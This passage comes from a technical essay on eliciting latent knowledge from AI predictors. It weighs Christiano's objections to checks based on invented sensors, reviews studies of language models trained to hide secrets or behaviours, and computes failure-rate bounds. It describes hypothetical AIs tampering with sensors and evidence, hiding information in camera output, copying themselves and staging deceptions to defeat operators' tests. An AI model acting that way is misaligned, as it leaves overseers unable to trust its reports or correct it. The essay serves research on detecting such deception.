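Christiano agreed that removing knowledge would make a real difference. He described it as a bet that a model that knew little enough about what people can do would have to "err on the side of assuming they know everything." But he doubted that anyone could remove this knowledge from an intelligent model without damaging it.

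His other objection, which would stand even if the removal were perfect, is that microphones fit everything else the model has learned and an invisible, untouchable camera doesn't. A generous guess about what people might be able to measure would include a device that detects vibrations in the air, but not that camera. The model could therefore predict the microphone correctly and still treat the impossible camera as a sign that something was wrong with the data.

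Maxwell's camera that produces upside-down pictures makes an easier test. If the ordinary picture is h pixels high and w pixels wide, and I(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, a camera turned upside down gives

I′(i, j) = I(h + 1 − i, w + 1 − j).

The operators can compute the right answer from any ordinary photograph, so they don't need to build the camera. A model that ignores the description fails the test. But a model can pass by predicting the usual picture and flipping it, even when that picture has been doctored. The test can therefore check whether the model follows the description, but not whether it has detected a theft.

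*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested a language model on a description kept out of its training. The model judged whether simple sums were correct, and each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers then described an evaluator with s = 0 and checked the model's answers by arithmetic.

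Across nine training runs, the model accepted an average of 21.6 percent of wrong sums, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without the descriptions. In six runs the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it still tended to agree, as the original model did. Anyone can check the arithmetic to see which runs failed, but nobody could do this for an impossible sensor. The test was also fairly easy, because rejecting wrong sums was already rewarded more in the part of the training range where s was below 1.

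The same researchers ran a second experiment in which they had nothing like arithmetic to check the answers against. They trained a model to write news articles for editors with four different political slants, then asked it to write for an unbiased one. The share of even-handed answers rose from 49.8 to 64.8 percent, though the model had scored 82.0 percent before any of this training. Closely related language models wrote the training articles and graded the results, so the researchers treat these scores as only a rough indication.

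### Looking afterwards

Some of Maxwell's invented readings describe facts that people can check later. To test the x-ray sensor, somebody can turn over the top card. To test the telepathic sensor, the operators can write an actor's instructions beforehand, seal them in an envelope, and open it after the forecast. These checks work well when nobody has interfered with the evidence.

One of Christiano's worries is that no experiment would reveal a problem. The AI may have tampered with the instruments that record the result, in a way that no sequence of actions can repair. It may also have tampered with the machinery that carries out the experiment, so that people see something other than what they requested.

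Christiano gives three reasons why running the experiment with the same sensors and motors that the AI uses might not prevent this, even though damaging them would also limit what the AI could do. The AI may have built other tools or copies of itself and no longer depend on the originals. It could make a camera's output look harmless to people while hiding useful information in the details of the video. Or it might accept the damage because it would gain more from tampering than it would lose.

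Christiano also worries, when discussing pivotal sensors, that an AI asked to expose a deception could stage one. The operators could allow only experiments simple enough for people to understand, but then a human experimenter faces what he calls "a very powerful manipulator."

A natural remedy is to count steps. Perhaps exposing an old deception is quicker than staging a new one, so the operators could suspect any vault in which an AI can produce alarming evidence within k steps. In Christiano's example, introduced earlier, undoing T = 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps, so the time needed to expose it is

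N = (T − 100)/10.

The quickest new deception takes about 100 steps, so k has to be below 100 or the operators will suspect untouched vaults too. The rule then catches tampering only if

T ≤ 10k + 100.

With k = 50, the test detects tampering of up to 600 steps. No permitted value of k detects tampering of 1,100 steps or more, so the vault the AI has worked on longest passes. If the AI has also made new deceptions harder to stage there, that vault will look safer than an untouched one.

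Operators could stop a plan partway through and inspect the vault before the deception is complete. But Christiano points out that some plans are fragile because, in an unpredictable environment, changing the action at step 17 might affect what is possible at step 140. Inspecting the vault during such a plan could therefore prevent the tampering that the inspection was meant to find. The operators would find no tampering and might then let the original plan run without interruption.

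### Truth that people built in

In a simulation, people can check predictions about a sensor that nobody could build. The program behind the simplified Python vault lists the vault's contents, and a more elaborate program could store what each simulated burglar plans to do. The operators could train a predictor on handwritten readings for some invented sensors, then compare its predictions for other invented sensors with the stored values.

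A wrong forecast could still mean either that the training failed or that the predictor never worked out the answer. *Is ELK enough?*, a forum post on whether a direct translator would always answer correctly, considers a plan that feeds every sensor exactly what it would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. The plan contains enough information to work out where the diamond is, but some reasonable kinds of predictor would answer "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, regardless of where it really was.

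Researchers have tried to remove this ambiguity by planting knowledge in language models. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 models to play a version of the party game Taboo. The researchers chose a secret word for each model, so they know what it is. The model gives hints about the word but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints.

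Each method had ten attempts per model and counted as successful if at least one was right. Asking directly never worked, and cleverer prompts worked for 17.5 percent of models. One method of reading the model's internal activations worked for 35 percent with one guess per attempt and 75 percent with five. Showing the hints to another language model and letting it guess worked best, at 95 percent.

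That result complicates any such check, because the guessing model had no access to the Taboo model's internals and still did better than the methods that used them. A model's prediction of a telepathic sensor's reading could likewise be right because it matched what any observer would guess from a person's glances. Correct predictions are evidence of latent knowledge only when an observer couldn't infer the answers from outside clues.

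A follow-up study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added models that follow a coded instruction and models that know the user's gender but deny it. The researchers first confirmed that each model had learned its secret. For instance, they asked the Taboo models to give hints about any word and checked whether the models chose the secret one.

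They also found a flaw in their earlier draft. They had trained two kinds of model without any unrelated conversations, which biased the activations toward the secret and made methods that read activations look unrealistically good on the Taboo models. They trained the final versions on ten times as many unrelated examples as examples related to the secret. Even then, a Taboo model asked directly for its word could refuse without representing the word internally, so its activations often held no trace of the word.

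Planting a secret in a model can also fail. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models with hidden behaviors such as flattering every user. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found no hidden behavior in one of the other six might have been right.

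How researchers train a hidden behavior into a model affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behavior through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An automated investigator identified the behavior in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest of the four combinations and 22.2 percent on the hardest, averaged over its tools. On the hardest models, the investigator did worse with most of the tools than with ordinary chat alone.

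*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the base model. A newer method, which describes activations in words, detected Taboo-related vocabulary such as "hint" and "secret word" for every Taboo version of two large models. On a smaller model, it found a signal at only one position in the prompt.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists three properties that a model withholding answers should have to be a useful test. It should withhold only what its overseer couldn't have found alone. It should resist attempts to extract the answers, because success against a model that reveals them easily proves little about the method used. It should also still have the knowledge, because otherwise an attempt could fail simply because there was nothing to extract.

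Another approach is to use knowledge that nobody planted for the experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese language models whose training leads them to give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. The researchers had another language model generate questions and selected 90 that tended to draw inaccurate answers for testing. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model and verified with a different one. Several methods made the answers more truthful, but none eliminated the false ones. These models are probably closer to a predictor with latent knowledge than a Taboo model is. However, they learned in training to suppress answers, while a predictor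 may never have had to give any.

### Three hundred passes

Suppose the operators have compared 300 forecasts with the truth and found no failures. If the real failure rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01.

If 300 checks turn up no failures, the operators can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent. When there are no failures in n checks, the limit is roughly 3/n for large n, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without a failure.

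The figure depends on the checks being independent. If the 300 consist of 30 recordings from each of ten staged scenes, and a model that gets one recording of a scene right gets all 30 right, there are only ten independent checks and the limit is 26 percent. *AuditBench* has the same issue, since its 56 models share 14 behaviors. If a method succeeded on all 56, the limit on its failure rate would be about 5 percent if the models were independent, but about 19 percent if only the 14 behaviors were independent.

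The checks must also be ones that a bad model would fail. If only three of the 300 episodes involve tampering, a human simulator could pass the other 297. Passing all three tampering episodes would only put the failure rate for tampering below 63 percent, which is too loose a bound to be of much use.

Reusing the same checks makes them weaker evidence, as Maxwell's warning about glancing at S2 suggests. A training method that produces wrong forecasts 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 checks. If the operators try ten such methods and keep any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent, assuming the results are independent. They need new checks for the method they choose.

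The 1 percent applies to episodes drawn the same way as those in the test. As with the radio model, a planner that searches many plans can find and favor the rare ones where the forecast is wrong.

None of this arithmetic applies to the telepathic sensor. Let r<sub>c</sub> be the failure rate for sensors the operators can check and r<sub>u</sub> the rate for sensors they can't. The 300 passes limit r<sub>c</sub>, but r<sub>u</sub> could still be anywhere between 0 and 1, even after 300,000 passes. The operators could only pick sensors whose readings they could verify. If they had instead picked at random from a list that included the telepathic sensor, the results would have been evidence about the whole list.

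*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested "readers," models that answer questions about the activations of Taboo models. In the clearest case, a reader trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Readers trained on a Taboo model with a different secret named it 71 percent of the time, and readers trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35 percent of the time. Anyone who tested a reader only on other words would have greatly overestimated how well it could find the secret word of the model it was trained on.

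To get from r<sub>c</sub> to r<sub>u</sub>, the operators need a reason to think the model makes both kinds of forecast in the same way. There was such a reason for the radio model that found people behind walls, because a wall weakens a reflection without changing its shape. For a predictor, mechanistic anomaly detection might provide one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the method as finding the normal explanation for why the diamond appears to stay in the vault, then testing whether that explanation still applies to a new input.

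The operators could do the same with sensors. They would find out why the model's forecasts are right for the microphone and the hidden card, then test whether the same explanation applies to its forecast of the burglar's intentions. They wouldn't need to know what the burglar intended. But the model might have got the checked readings right by following the fabrication hypothesis. In that case, the fabrication hypothesis would be the normal explanation, and a live forecast made in the same way would pass the test.

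| Check | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out sensor | Forecasts that a real device contradicts | Deceptions that fool that device too |
| Fixed recording in place of the held-out sensor | A planner that gains by fooling that sensor | Plans that fool it by accident, or that survive because the operators rejected the others |
| Removed sensor type | Failure to forecast an unfamiliar device from its description | Knowledge that survived the removal, and strange forecasts for devices that physics forbids |
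| Upside-down camera | A model that ignores the description | A wrong picture of the room, correctly turned over |
| Experiment after the event | Errors about facts that leave a trace | Tampering with the evidence, or tampering that takes too long to undo |
| Simulated world | Failure on impossible sensors inside the simulation | Different behavior on real recordings |
| Planted secret | Methods that miss secrets planted in that way | Failure on knowledge that the model acquired differently |
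| Comparison of internal explanations | Forecasts that the model makes in a new way | A bad rule that also produced the checked forecasts |
| 300 independent passes | A failure rate above about 1 percent on similar cases | Any failure rate at all on a sensor nobody can check |
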